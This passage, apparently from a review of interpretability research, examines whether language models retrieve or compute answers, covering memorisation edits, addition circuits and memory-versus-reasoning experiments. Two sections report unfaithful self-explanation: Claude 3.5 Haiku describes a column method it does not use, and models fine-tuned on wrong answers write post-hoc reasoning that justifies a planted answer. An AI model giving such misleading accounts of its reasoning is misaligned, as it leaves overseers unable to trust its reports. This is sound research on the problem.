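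Similar gradients can also reflect a shared format rather than a shared task. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false or a choice of four letters. On a scale where 1 is identical, gradients had a similarity of about 0.4 for different tasks in the same format, and about zero for the same task in different kinds of format. Kim and colleagues studied fine-tuning examples and left out the correction for H, so the result doesn't apply directly to Ruis and colleagues' training documents, but it does show why the control questions were necessary.

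Ruis and colleagues used a sample of the training documents because ranking all of them by influence on a single question takes about as much computation as training the model. Later work has examined far more data, but by matching text rather than ranking documents by influence.

### Removing weights that few inputs use

H in the influence formula describes the *curvature* of the loss. Near a setting of the weights that training has made nearly optimal, moving a distance δ in some direction raises the loss by about

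½ × k × δ²

where k is the curvature in that direction. A direction here means a particular combination of weights that change together. With δ = 0.1, a curvature of 100 raises the loss by 0.5, while a curvature of 1 raises it by only 0.005.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire used curvature to separate the weights behind recited text from those behind more general abilities. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved, since a small change to the weights can ruin exact recall. Merullo and colleagues averaged the curvature over many examples and found the reverse, with the loss curving less for the weights behind recited text than for those behind general abilities.

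Suppose one direction matters a little to each of 10,000 texts, with a curvature of 2 for every one, and therefore an average of 2. Another direction helps the model recite a single text, with a curvature of 500 for that text and zero for the rest, which gives an average of 0.05. Each memorised text has its own sharp directions, so these are nearly flat on average, while directions that many texts share keep their curvature.

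Computing the full curvature of a large model is not feasible, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. It divides each weight matrix into components that each respond to one input pattern and write one output pattern. A component's average curvature is roughly how strongly its input pattern appears in ordinary text, multiplied by how sensitive the loss is to its output pattern. In the language model OLMo-2 7B, the researchers ranked the components of certain MLP weight matrices in layers 23 to 25, out of 32, by curvature. They kept the top components that together accounted for 60 percent of the total and deleted the rest.

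The ranking itself uses no list of memorised passages, although they did use such passages to choose the layers. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9 percent of a test set of memorised passages exactly. Afterwards it completed 3.4 percent. On famous quotations, the figure fell to 16.1 percent, while an earlier method that learns which weights to remove from examples of memorised text left it at 60 percent. The edit did make the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its effect on other abilities varied widely:

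| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The quiz benchmark TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison because it can be run with or without the relevant Wikipedia page. After the edit, the model's score fell from 78 to 65 percent without the page, but only from 76 to 72 percent with it. The edited model could still read and answer the questions but had lost some of the facts.

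The scores above 100 percent need more caution. Merullo and colleagues give an example in which the edit corrected an answer about the expression "False or not (True) and False". The edited model still wrongly judged "False or not (True)" to be true, and it reached the right answer only because it also grouped the expression incorrectly. On some of the logic tasks, the original model was already close to chance, so its accuracy had little room to fall. It scored 15.2 percent at keeping track of seven shuffled objects, where guessing would give about 14.

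Performance fell more on mathematics than on factual recall, which is surprising if arithmetic is a form of reasoning. In one problem from a school maths benchmark, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model correctly worked out that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse 160, and both wrote 20 + 80 + 160, but the original model gave the total as 260 and the edited one as 220. The edited model still set up the problem correctly and got only the final sum wrong, though Merullo and colleagues note that other answers changed more than this.

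They offer two explanations. A model of this size may have memorised many sums, in which case the edit removed stored answers. Or it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Such machinery would look flat on average even if it carried out a real procedure, and deleting part of it would spoil the calculation.

The results for facts show why the edit can't be used to choose between these readings. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by only a few points, while the rarest relations, such as a company and its chief executive, lost 78 percent of their original accuracy. A stored fact can therefore survive the edit if enough text depends on it. The edit separates widely used weights from narrowly used ones, which only partly matches the distinction between computation and retrieval. To tell whether the lost sums were stored or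 calculated, one has to trace how a model adds.

Merullo and colleagues also edited an image classifier that they had trained with a tenth of its labels wrong. Before the edit, the network gave the wrong label it had been taught for 81.6 percent of the mislabelled images and the true label for 10.5 percent. Afterwards, these figures were 3.5 and 66.5 percent. The network could therefore identify the object in most of these images but had been producing the memorised label instead.

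### Does anything correspond to reaction time?

Psychologists got much of their evidence about retrieval from how long people take to answer. A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers, so the time per token doesn't indicate whether the model retrieved or computed the answer. Two substitutes are the layer at which the answer first becomes detectable inside the model and the number of tokens the model writes before answering. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) warns that these are different kinds of timing. Layers are steps within one prediction, while tokens are written one after another, and neither corresponds directly to time in a brain.

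Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, tested the first substitute with phrases such as "play it by ear", whose last word is hard to guess without having seen the phrase. Language models of the time completed between 28 and 48 percent of the 814 idioms tested. Haviv and colleagues then converted each layer's activity into a provisional prediction. For idioms that a model knew, the right word rose to the top of the ranked predictions in the early and middle layers, while its probability stayed low. Its probability then rose steeply in the last layers, to more than 60 percent. Other predictions showed these two phases less clearly, and a simple classifier could tell memorised idioms from the rest 77 to 85 percent of the time.

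This looks like a sign of recall, but it may partly reflect certainty, because a known idiom has one right ending while an ordinary sentence can continue in many ways. A better comparison would be with an answer that the model has to compute but that also has only one right value, such as a sum. The timing of recall also varies. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), recalled facts with one-token answers first appeared around layer 15 of one model, but the first token of a longer recalled answer appeared around layer 25.

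In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found no sign that Llama 3.1 70B uses more of its layers on harder problems. They measured how strongly each layer affected later computation, then averaged the layers' positions, weighting each by its effect. The average was the same for easy and hard competition problems and did not depend on how many steps a question required. The second half of the network mostly refined the prediction for the current token. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reached the same conclusion, including for models trained to write long chains of thought.

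Training seems to make a difference, however. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) varied difficulty by changing the number of links in a chain of family relations. It found that models used more layers on harder problems most clearly when they were fine-tuned on that task without much constraint, while the evidence in general-purpose models was mixed. Depth is therefore a poor general measure of how many steps a model computes, though it might work for a model trained on a narrow task.

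The number of reasoning tokens looks more promising. De Varda and colleagues reported in 2025 that the length of the chain of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, predicted how long people took on the same problems. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, give the average correlation within a task as 0.57 and the correlation across tasks as 0.97, though the second figure is based on only seven tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports that the correlations within single tasks ranged from 0.34 to 0.89.

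Critics replied that models may have learned how much to write without needing the steps they write. Vankov and colleagues noted that a model can produce a long chain of thought even for 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting barely affected its accuracy on most tasks. Others objected that the written steps may not reflect the underlying computation, or that two systems can behave alike but work differently.

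Hu and Wang tested the link again with two open-weight models from OpenAI, at low, medium and high effort. The correlations hardly changed between settings, but neither did the number of tokens the models wrote on arithmetic, so this is weak evidence about whether the extra writing matters. Their comparison of different sums is more informative. People took reliably longer over sums that needed a carry when the numbers appeared as digits, but not when they appeared as words. The smaller model did not reliably write more for carries in digits, but the larger one wrote significantly more, a difference that a fixed habit of writing long answers would not produce.

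Other results are less consistent. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people's times correlated at 0.67 with problem length, so length alone could explain a link between those times and the number of tokens. For at least one model, the link remained strong after correcting for length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used invented words and found an inconsistent link for OpenAI's o4-mini and none for DeepSeek-R1.

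Even a perfect correlation would show only that problems hard for people also make models write more. Logan and Rickard studied retrieval by following the same problems through practice and checking whether extra counting steps still added time. An equivalent test would compare sums that appeared often in a model's training data with equally hard sums that appeared rarely. If the model had switched to memory, it should use fewer tokens on the familiar sums, and the number of carries should no longer affect how many it uses. A measure of difficulty alone can't replace this test, since a problem can be hard because its answer is difficult to recall or because it takes many steps. One such measure is *effective dimension*, the number of independent directions a model's internal state moves through as it writes. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), it was higher for the harder of two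 maths problems about 96 percent of the time in a model with 7 billion weights.

### Which methods agree, and what they require

Influence functions and the curvature edit give similar results for facts. Ruis and colleagues found that each factual answer depended on its own set of documents, and Merullo and colleagues found that rare facts depended on weights used for little else. Both studies looked only at MLP weights and used closely related approximations of curvature, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

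The two methods appear to conflict on arithmetic, which looked like the use of a procedure in one study and like recitation in the other. The studies used different models, but they also measured different parts of an answer. Ruis and colleagues calculated influence over all the written working, most of which is the plan and its wording. In the sheep problem, the edit left that part intact and damaged only one number. A model could have learned the plan from documents that demonstrate a method and still retrieve each small sum from memory, much as people doing column addition rely on remembered digit sums.

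The evidence is also mixed on where networks store memories. Haviv and colleagues found that disabling MLP units in early layers damaged the recall of idioms, while disabling them in upper layers did not. Merullo and colleagues removed most recitation by editing layers well past the middle. Networks may store long passages differently from idioms, or the edit may have blocked text that earlier layers had already begun to retrieve.

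| Method | Training data needed | Access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for matching text | All of it | No |
| Retraining without chosen text | All of it | Trains a new model |
| Influence functions | A large sample | Yes |
| Curvature edit | A sample | Yes |
| Layer at which the answer appears | None | Yes |
| Small changes to the question | None | No |
| Number of reasoning tokens | None | No |

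People outside the company that built a closed model can use only the last two methods, and the second of those only if the company reveals the token count. The results of both depend on the difficulty of the task as well as the network's strategy. The methods that can trace an answer to its source are available mainly to developers and to researchers who study fully open models such as OLMo.

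## What does a language model do when it adds two numbers?

Researchers have traced addition in language models more closely than almost any other task. Many models read and write numbers up to a few hundred as single tokens, so they answer 36 + 59 in one pass through the network, with no written working. Researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 and see which parts of the model respond to which sums. They have not found a table of 10,000 answers or the column method taught in schools.

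### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the arithmetic circuit in four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers. They used *activation patching*, which means running the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, while replacing the activity of a single part with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17. The part mattered if this made the right answer less likely or the other problem's answer more likely.

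The circuit accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance on arithmetic, by a measure that tracks the score of the right answer. Addition needed only six attention heads. Three of them copy the first number, the operation sign and the second number to the end of the prompt, where MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 *neurons* (single units of an MLP block) per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough. An active neuron can raise the scores of certain answers.

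Most of these neurons respond to a simple property of a number or of the answer. Some respond to a range, such as answers between 150 and 180. Others respond to numbers with a particular remainder, such as odd numbers, or to a pattern of digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units. A few respond when the two numbers are equal. In division, some neurons favour a handful of unrelated answers, such as 4, 5 and 7, which looks more like storage.

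None of these rules can find the answer alone, but their votes add up. Suppose four groups of neurons respond to 36 + 59, each adding one or two points to every answer that fits its rule:

| Possible answer | From 80 to 109 (2) | Ends in 5 (2) | Odd (1) | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 (1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 105 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
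| 101 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Without the last group, 85, 95 and 105 would tie. Nikankin and colleagues found something similar in the model's real mistakes. The problems it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the problems it got right, but those neurons contributed less in total to the right answer.

An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one kind of rule. That figure is a little high, because the researchers chose the kinds after looking at the neurons and counted a 60 percent overlap with a rule as a match. The ablations are better evidence. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95 percent by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Disabling neurons for several rules that applied to the same problem did much more damage than disabling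 the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply.

The rules appeared gradually during training. In Pythia 6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout training, the neurons still in use at the end already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance at every stage examined. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at each stage, so the analysis found no sign of the model switching from a lookup table to a rule, as happens in grokking. But the analysis began at step 23,000 of 143,000, when the model could already do arithmetic fairly well, so it would have missed an earlier period of memorising.

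### Two paths to 95

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made of 30 million *features*. Features are units that are active on few inputs and often have a recognisable meaning. The researchers traced which features influenced which, then tested the result by changing those features in the real model.

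Haiku uses two paths at once to add 36 and 59. One path combines "near 36" and "near 60" into a rough total, "near 92". The other uses only the last digits: a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The rough total can be wrong by almost 5 without causing a mistake, because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are ten away from the right answer. The model doesn't need a separate step to carry the 1, because the rough total already includes it.

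When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the 95 in that conversation and found the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Adults who say they remember 4 + 3 may make a comparable mistake, if they are really counting very fast.

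The last-digit feature is an entry in a lookup table of digit sums rather than whole problems, and Haiku uses it far outside arithmetic exercises. The feature was active in a column of astronomical measurements, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. A model that had memorised particular sums, or the citation itself, would probably not make this mistake.

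A digit sum can also be one step in a longer calculation. On (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 push Haiku towards answering 9, but other features, which respond to the type of expression, make it use the 9 to reach 27. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Memory or Reasoning?* that models usually take in a whole mixed expression and then gather the information at the last token to produce the result. For some expressions, though, the final result depended on the model first producing an intermediate result at that token.

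Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they published are successes.

### Numbers on circles

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, on sums of numbers up to 260. The model reached 99.7 percent accuracy on sums it had not seen. Its activity contained *Fourier features*, which rise and fall in regular waves as a number increases. A wave that repeats every 2 numbers separates odd from even, and one that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit. Very long waves indicate the number's approximate size.

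When the researchers then removed the long waves from the MLP blocks, accuracy fell to 36 percent. The errors were 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right but the size of the answer was wrong. Removing the short waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78 percent, with errors of less than 6. Removing the long waves from attention or the short waves from the MLP blocks left accuracy at 98 to 99 percent. This is strong evidence for a division of labour much like Haiku's two paths.

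The model had learned these waves from ordinary text before it was trained on sums. A smaller version of GPT-2 trained only on sums reached 54 percent accuracy. When it was given the number representations learned in ordinary training, it reached 100 percent in all five runs.

Zhou and colleagues also found that all the errors GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made were multiples of 10, and they take this as a sign that these closed models use the same mechanism. This is weak evidence, because forgetting to carry also gives errors of 10 or 100. Someone who uses the column method on 36 + 59 and forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85 instead of 95.

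Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the representation more exactly. In three models of 6 to 8 billion weights, they approximated the activity for a number a from 0 to 99 with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity places the number on a line, and each pair places it on a circle that repeats every T numbers. Together, a line and a circle make a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotating, like the small network that learned modular addition. When the sum is 36 + 59, each unit on the circle for 10 is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is 180 after subtracting a full turn, the position of 5. On the circle for 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 342 degrees, the position of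 95.

As in that small network, using several circles helps separate the right answer from its neighbours. On the circle for 100, 94 is only 3.6 degrees from 95, but on the circle for 10 it is 36 degrees away.

To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on the wrong first number, then inserted either the real activity for the right number or the nine-quantity approximation of it. The real activity raised the score of the right answer by 8.3 points, and the approximation raised it by 7.2. In GPT-J, one of the three models, attention heads bring the two numbers together in the middle layers, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the rotation. They also say the rotation may be only one of several methods the models use, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B, where the helix for the sum mattered less.

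### Are these the same method?

The accounts mostly describe the same process at different levels. A neuron for "ends in 5" can get its information from the circle for 10, and a neuron for "between 80 and 109" can get it from the line and the circle for 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J responded in waves with the same four periods as the helix. Nikankin and colleagues, who had also studied GPT-J, regard the Fourier features as part of a larger mechanism.

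The two accounts still differ on the central step. If the model rotates, the neurons together carry out one operation that handles every pair of numbers. If it combines many separate heuristics, any one of them could be missing or faulty on its own. Haiku's "6 + 9" feature looks more like a table entry than a rotation. Some of the heuristics also need remainders on division by numbers such as 7 or 9, which the four circles don't provide directly. The evidence that models represent numbers partly as circles is very good, but nobody has isolated the rotation in a language model, so the evidence for separate rules is currently stronger than the evidence for rotation.

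### Longer numbers

The three accounts come from numbers that fit in a single token, and none of these studies tested the mechanism on much longer numbers or in another base. The accounts do imply what should happen:

| Account | Longer numbers | Another base |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics | New ranges need new rules | Rules about final digits fail |
| Two paths | The size estimate becomes too rough | The digit table is wrong |
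| Circles | Larger circles or a new method | A new circle, or conversion from base 10 |

With longer numbers, a model has to write the answer in several pieces from left to right, but carries move from right to left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models deal with this by looking only one column ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, a model must know whether the middle column carries. That column would carry if its digits added up to 10 or more, and wouldn't if they added up to 8 or less. But 4 + 5 is 9, so it carries only if the last column does. A model that looks only one column ahead therefore has to guess whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

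Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, which write one digit at a time, did well on test sets where looking one column ahead was enough to determine the carry, and struggled on those where the middle digits added up to 9. Probes applied to these models as they wrote the first digit could identify the last digit of the answer less than 24 percent of the time. Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits as one token, contained information about all three.

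Baeumel and colleagues also calculate that this heuristic should get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, close to the 94.6 to 98.0 percent they measured. But their calculation treats all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, 10 of the 100 pairs add up to 9, where the heuristic has to guess, so it should be right 95 percent of the time if the guess is fair. The special test sets are therefore better evidence than the close match.

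*Close enough?* (2026) gives another explanation for errors in sums of about ten digits. The model may have only an imprecise estimate of the carry, which noise can push over the boundary between one digit and the next. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found a structure that fits this explanation in models adding several numbers. The model's activity falls into groups according to the digit it is about to write, and each group divides further by the incoming carry.

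Both explanations fit the carrying errors that Bie and colleagues found in columns that added up to 9 or 10. These totals include any carried 1, so a total of 10 can come from 4 + 6, where looking one column ahead is enough to predict the carry, or from 4 + 5 plus a carried 1, where it isn't. Counting these cases separately would help decide between the explanations.

Some of the other errors were related to how the model reads numbers. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so any other length leaves a shorter group at the end. Accuracy sometimes even rose as the numbers got longer, which the column method doesn't explain.

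### Another base, written steps and tools

The closest test of arithmetic in another base uses clocks and calendars. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds hours, days and months. To find the month five months after October, the model first adds 10 and 5 in base 10, using the same Fourier features as in plain addition. It then converts 15 to 3, or March, because months repeat in a cycle of 12. It uses the same method for days and hours, with cycles of 7 and 24. The researchers traced the addition to only 28 neurons. This suggests that a model faced with base 9 might also add in base 10 and convert the result. However, months have familiar names and a single cycle, while a long sum in base 9 needs a conversion in every column.

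Written steps make that possible. In *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025), a specially trained model correctly added two seven-digit numbers in base 7, writing out its working from right to left. In the second column, it wrote that 6 + 3 is 9, that 9 is 12 in base 7, and that it should therefore write 2 and carry 1. In *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026), a model multiplied 6 by 7 in base 8 by working out 42 and converting it to 52.

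These are single examples, but they show models writing out the method that Haiku described but didn't use. Each column needs only a small sum and a conversion. A model can therefore carry out a procedure in writing that it doesn't use when it answers immediately. A similar change of method may partly explain why GPT-5 gets better at addition when it reasons more.

A model that can run code doesn't need to do the addition itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that Bie and colleagues allowed to run code, usually wrote a short Python program. Its remaining errors came from not running the program or from miscopying the result. A high score with tools is therefore little evidence of how the model's weights perform addition.

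### A scale instead of two classes

Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 doesn't fit neatly under retrieval or computation. The model recalls that 6 and 9 give a final 5, but it uses this on sums it may never have seen. A more useful measure is how many problems each stored piece helps with. For the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the counts are:

| What the model stores | Sums it helps with |
|---|---|
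| 36 + 59 = 95, in either order | 2 |
| 6 and 9 give a final 5, in either order | 200 |
| The total is from 80 to 109 | 2,755 |
| The total is odd | 5,000 |
| A full method of addition | 10,000 |

Retrieval and computation are the two ends of this scale, and the models studied here mostly work between them. The scale may also explain why the curvature edit damaged arithmetic, because a neuron can help with thousands of sums but little other text.

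Other work suggests that models move along the scale as they learn, and that it matters how widely a mechanism applies. Deng and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* that models learning multiplication first pick up shortcuts that depend on a few input tokens, then more complicated ones. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. It reports that models' use of shared circuits predicted whether they could generalise from one format to another.

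However, counting the problems a method solves doesn't show whether it works on longer numbers. The column method extends to numbers of any length, but a collection of rules for numbers below 1,000 might answer every one of those sums correctly and still fail on four-digit numbers.

Transformers can learn to handle carries systematically. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add multi-digit numbers and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit representation of the carry in a small model trained on multiplication in a suitable format. The paper argues that large language models lack a systematic carry because their training data never required one. This is plausible, since a few good heuristics are enough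 for most of the short sums people write down, but testing it would require training a large model on suitable data.

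## Does a network pick one strategy or run both at once?

Logan proposed that people retrieve and compute an answer at the same time and use whichever finishes first, while Rickard proposed that they complete only one of the two on each trial. A network could also do one or both. It might look up the answer when it recognises a question, without computing one, or it might compute an answer every time and replace it whenever it has a stored one. To tell which, researchers have studied networks that memorised wrong answers, so that retrieval and computation give different results.

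### The right answer behind a wrong label

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and gave 5 percent of them a random wrong answer. For example, the network might see 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of the wrong answer differed from the right one, so the network could not get any of its digits by adding correctly.

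The network first learned to add. By step 4,000 of training, it gave the right answer to nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had been shown only wrong answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to give those wrong answers, and by the end it had memorised nearly all of them while still adding new numbers correctly.

Du and colleagues then converted each layer's activity into a provisional prediction of the answer's first digit. One layer before the end, this prediction was right for about 50 percent of the mislabelled sums and matched the memorised answer for about 10 percent, roughly what guessing would give. At the last layer, it was right for about 0 percent and matched the memorised answer for about 100 percent. The network evidently still computed these sums, then replaced the result in the last layer. When the researchers supplied the right first digit, the network almost always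 completed the answer correctly.

They found something similar with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" An eight-layer network had to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen. When the training answer was a wrong name, a probe in the middle of the network still identified the right one more than 30 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing.

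Du and colleagues also tested whether the memorised answers depended on these intermediate steps. They removed Drew from the network's activity until a probe could identify him less than 10 percent of the time. The network then got worse at giving the memorised answers, even though recalling a memorised wrong answer to the question about Adam doesn't, in principle, require Drew. The damage was smaller than on new questions, where Drew is necessary.

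Ablations of the addition network support the same conclusion. Disabling the attention heads that read the thousands digits badly damaged ordinary addition but harmed the memorised answers less. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits harmed the memorised answers about as much as the first ablation did, but had little effect on ordinary addition. A lookup that needed the whole question as its key should have failed completely in both cases. The memory seems instead to be spread over several parts of the question, so losing one part only weakens it.

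One neuron shows how the override works. The network had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. Before the network memorised this error, the neuron was active for totals from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000. Afterwards it still followed this pattern for most sums, but its activity on 3536 + 4028 had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. Du and colleagues call this an *outlier heuristic*, a partial rule with an exception. When they restored the activity that the MLP blocks had produced before memorisation, the memorised answers mostly disappeared and performance on new sums barely fell.

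These results don't look much like Logan's race. The computed answer is readable first, but the network outputs the remembered one, and the memory depends partly on the computation it overrides. Rickard's theory doesn't fit well either, because the unused strategy often still produces an answer.

However, these were small networks that had learned a rule before they memorised its exceptions. A network that groks memorises first and learns the rule later, and a stored fact like the capital of France has no computed answer to override. There is some sign that the pattern extends further, since the image classifier that Merullo and colleagues edited could still correctly name most of the objects it had learned to mislabel. *From Observation to Intervention* suggests a similar test for people who have learned a corrected fact, which is to check whether the brain reactivates the old fact first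 and whether the old fact remains detectable after it has stopped controlling the response.

### Memory against a chain of thought

Reasoning models can also combine the two strategies within a long written answer. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) interfered with each strategy separately, using only questions that a model had answered correctly. They disrupted reasoning by adding a misleading cue to the model's own chain of thought, such as a remark that a reliable expert favours answer B. They disrupted retrieval by fine-tuning the model to associate the question with a wrong answer.

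They measured two success rates. The *reasoning perturbation success rate* is the share of questions on which the model switches to the answer in the cue. The *retrieval perturbation success rate* is the share on which it gives the planted answer. They also applied both at once, sometimes with the same wrong answer and sometimes with two different ones, which sets up a tug-of-war. On 400 questions with free-form answers, the results were:

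| Model | Planted memory only | Cue only | Both, same answer | Tug-of-war: cue wins | Tug-of-war: memory wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 32.0% | 56.3% | 65.2% | 45.8% | 18.1% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.2% | 12.1% | 55.2% |
| Phi4-mini | 9.5% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 17.9% | 34.0% | 27.7% | 9.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning and retrieval operate at the same time and reinforce each other when they agree. The table alone doesn't establish this, because both success rates would also be above zero if a model relied on memory for some questions and on reasoning for the rest. Rickard made the same point about averages that combine trials solved in different ways.

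The higher rate when the cue and the planted memory give the same wrong answer also doesn't require them to reinforce each other. If they acted independently on R1-Llama-8B, at least one would succeed on 1 − (1 − 0.320) × (1 − 0.563), or 70 percent of questions, compared with the measured 65 percent. For the other three models, independence predicts 75, 41 and 30 percent, close to the measured 77, 43 and 34.

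In the tug-of-war test, two of the models gave the planted answer nearly twice as often when a cue favoured a different answer as when there was no cue. This is surprising, because competition would be expected to make each influence less successful. Perhaps the cue made the models less likely to give their original answer, and the planted answer was the next most likely. The tests also differed in that the models wrote their own reasoning in the memory-only test but continued from supplied reasoning in the tug-of-war.

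Tracking the answers as the model reasons gives better evidence that both strategies operate on a single question. Wang and colleagues made the model give an immediate answer after each written step and recorded the scores of the original answer and the planted one. In the examples where reasoning determined the final answer, the planted answer started with a high score, which fell as the original answer's score rose. Where memory determined the final answer, the planted answer's score stayed higher throughout. So a model can have a remembered answer available from the start and still give a different one that it reaches by reasoning.

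This helps to explain why planted memories often failed. When models had to answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, they gave the planted answer 88 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the subject. With a chain of thought, the planted answers in the table succeeded on only 10 to 32 percent of questions, though the questions were different.

### When does memory win?

Both success rates were lower in mathematics and logic than in other subjects, and lower in larger models. They were higher in models trained by *distillation* (learning to imitate reasoning written by a stronger model) than in models that Wang and colleagues class as trained by reinforcement learning. But these two groups came from different model families, so they differed in more than their training.

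The two rates are also hard to interpret as measures of strategy. Wang and colleagues treat a low success rate for cues as a sign that the model relies on its own reasoning, but a model that ignored its chain of thought would also have a low rate. A model that follows a cue may do so only because the cue cites an expert. The rate for planted memories is easier to interpret, because the planted answer can only have come from the weights.

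Sometimes the chain of thought is an argument for the planted answer. R1-Qwen-7B originally reasoned correctly that the Krebs cycle takes place in the mitochondrial matrix. After being fine-tuned on a wrong answer, it wrote several paragraphs about the parts of a mitochondrion and concluded that the cycle takes place in the space between the membranes. Wang and colleagues call this *post-hoc explanation*, and found it most often in distilled models. Someone who read only the reasoning could not tell that the answer came from memory.

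Their measure counts every case in which the written reasoning supports the planted answer and the model gives that answer. It therefore can't distinguish between reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen and reasoning that genuinely derived the answer after the planted memory caused an error at an early step. The step-by-step scores suggest justification in the examples where the planted answer scored highest from the beginning.

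Wang and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that determine which strategy produces the answer. In R1-Llama-8B, the attention heads whose activity best predicted the outcome were in layers 12 to 16. When the researchers replaced the activity of the top 5 percent of heads with their activity from before the memory was planted, the model returned to its original answer in 87.2 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent for random heads. The reverse replacement produced the planted answer in 89.5 percent of cases, compared with 2.1 percent for random heads. These heads clearly affect the answer, but they may only carry it rather than determine which strategy the model uses.

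### Making a model forget during training

If a model can remember an answer, reinforcement learning may reward it for doing so. In the method that Wang and colleagues used, the model makes eight attempts at a question, and training strengthens each attempt according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (score of the attempt − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

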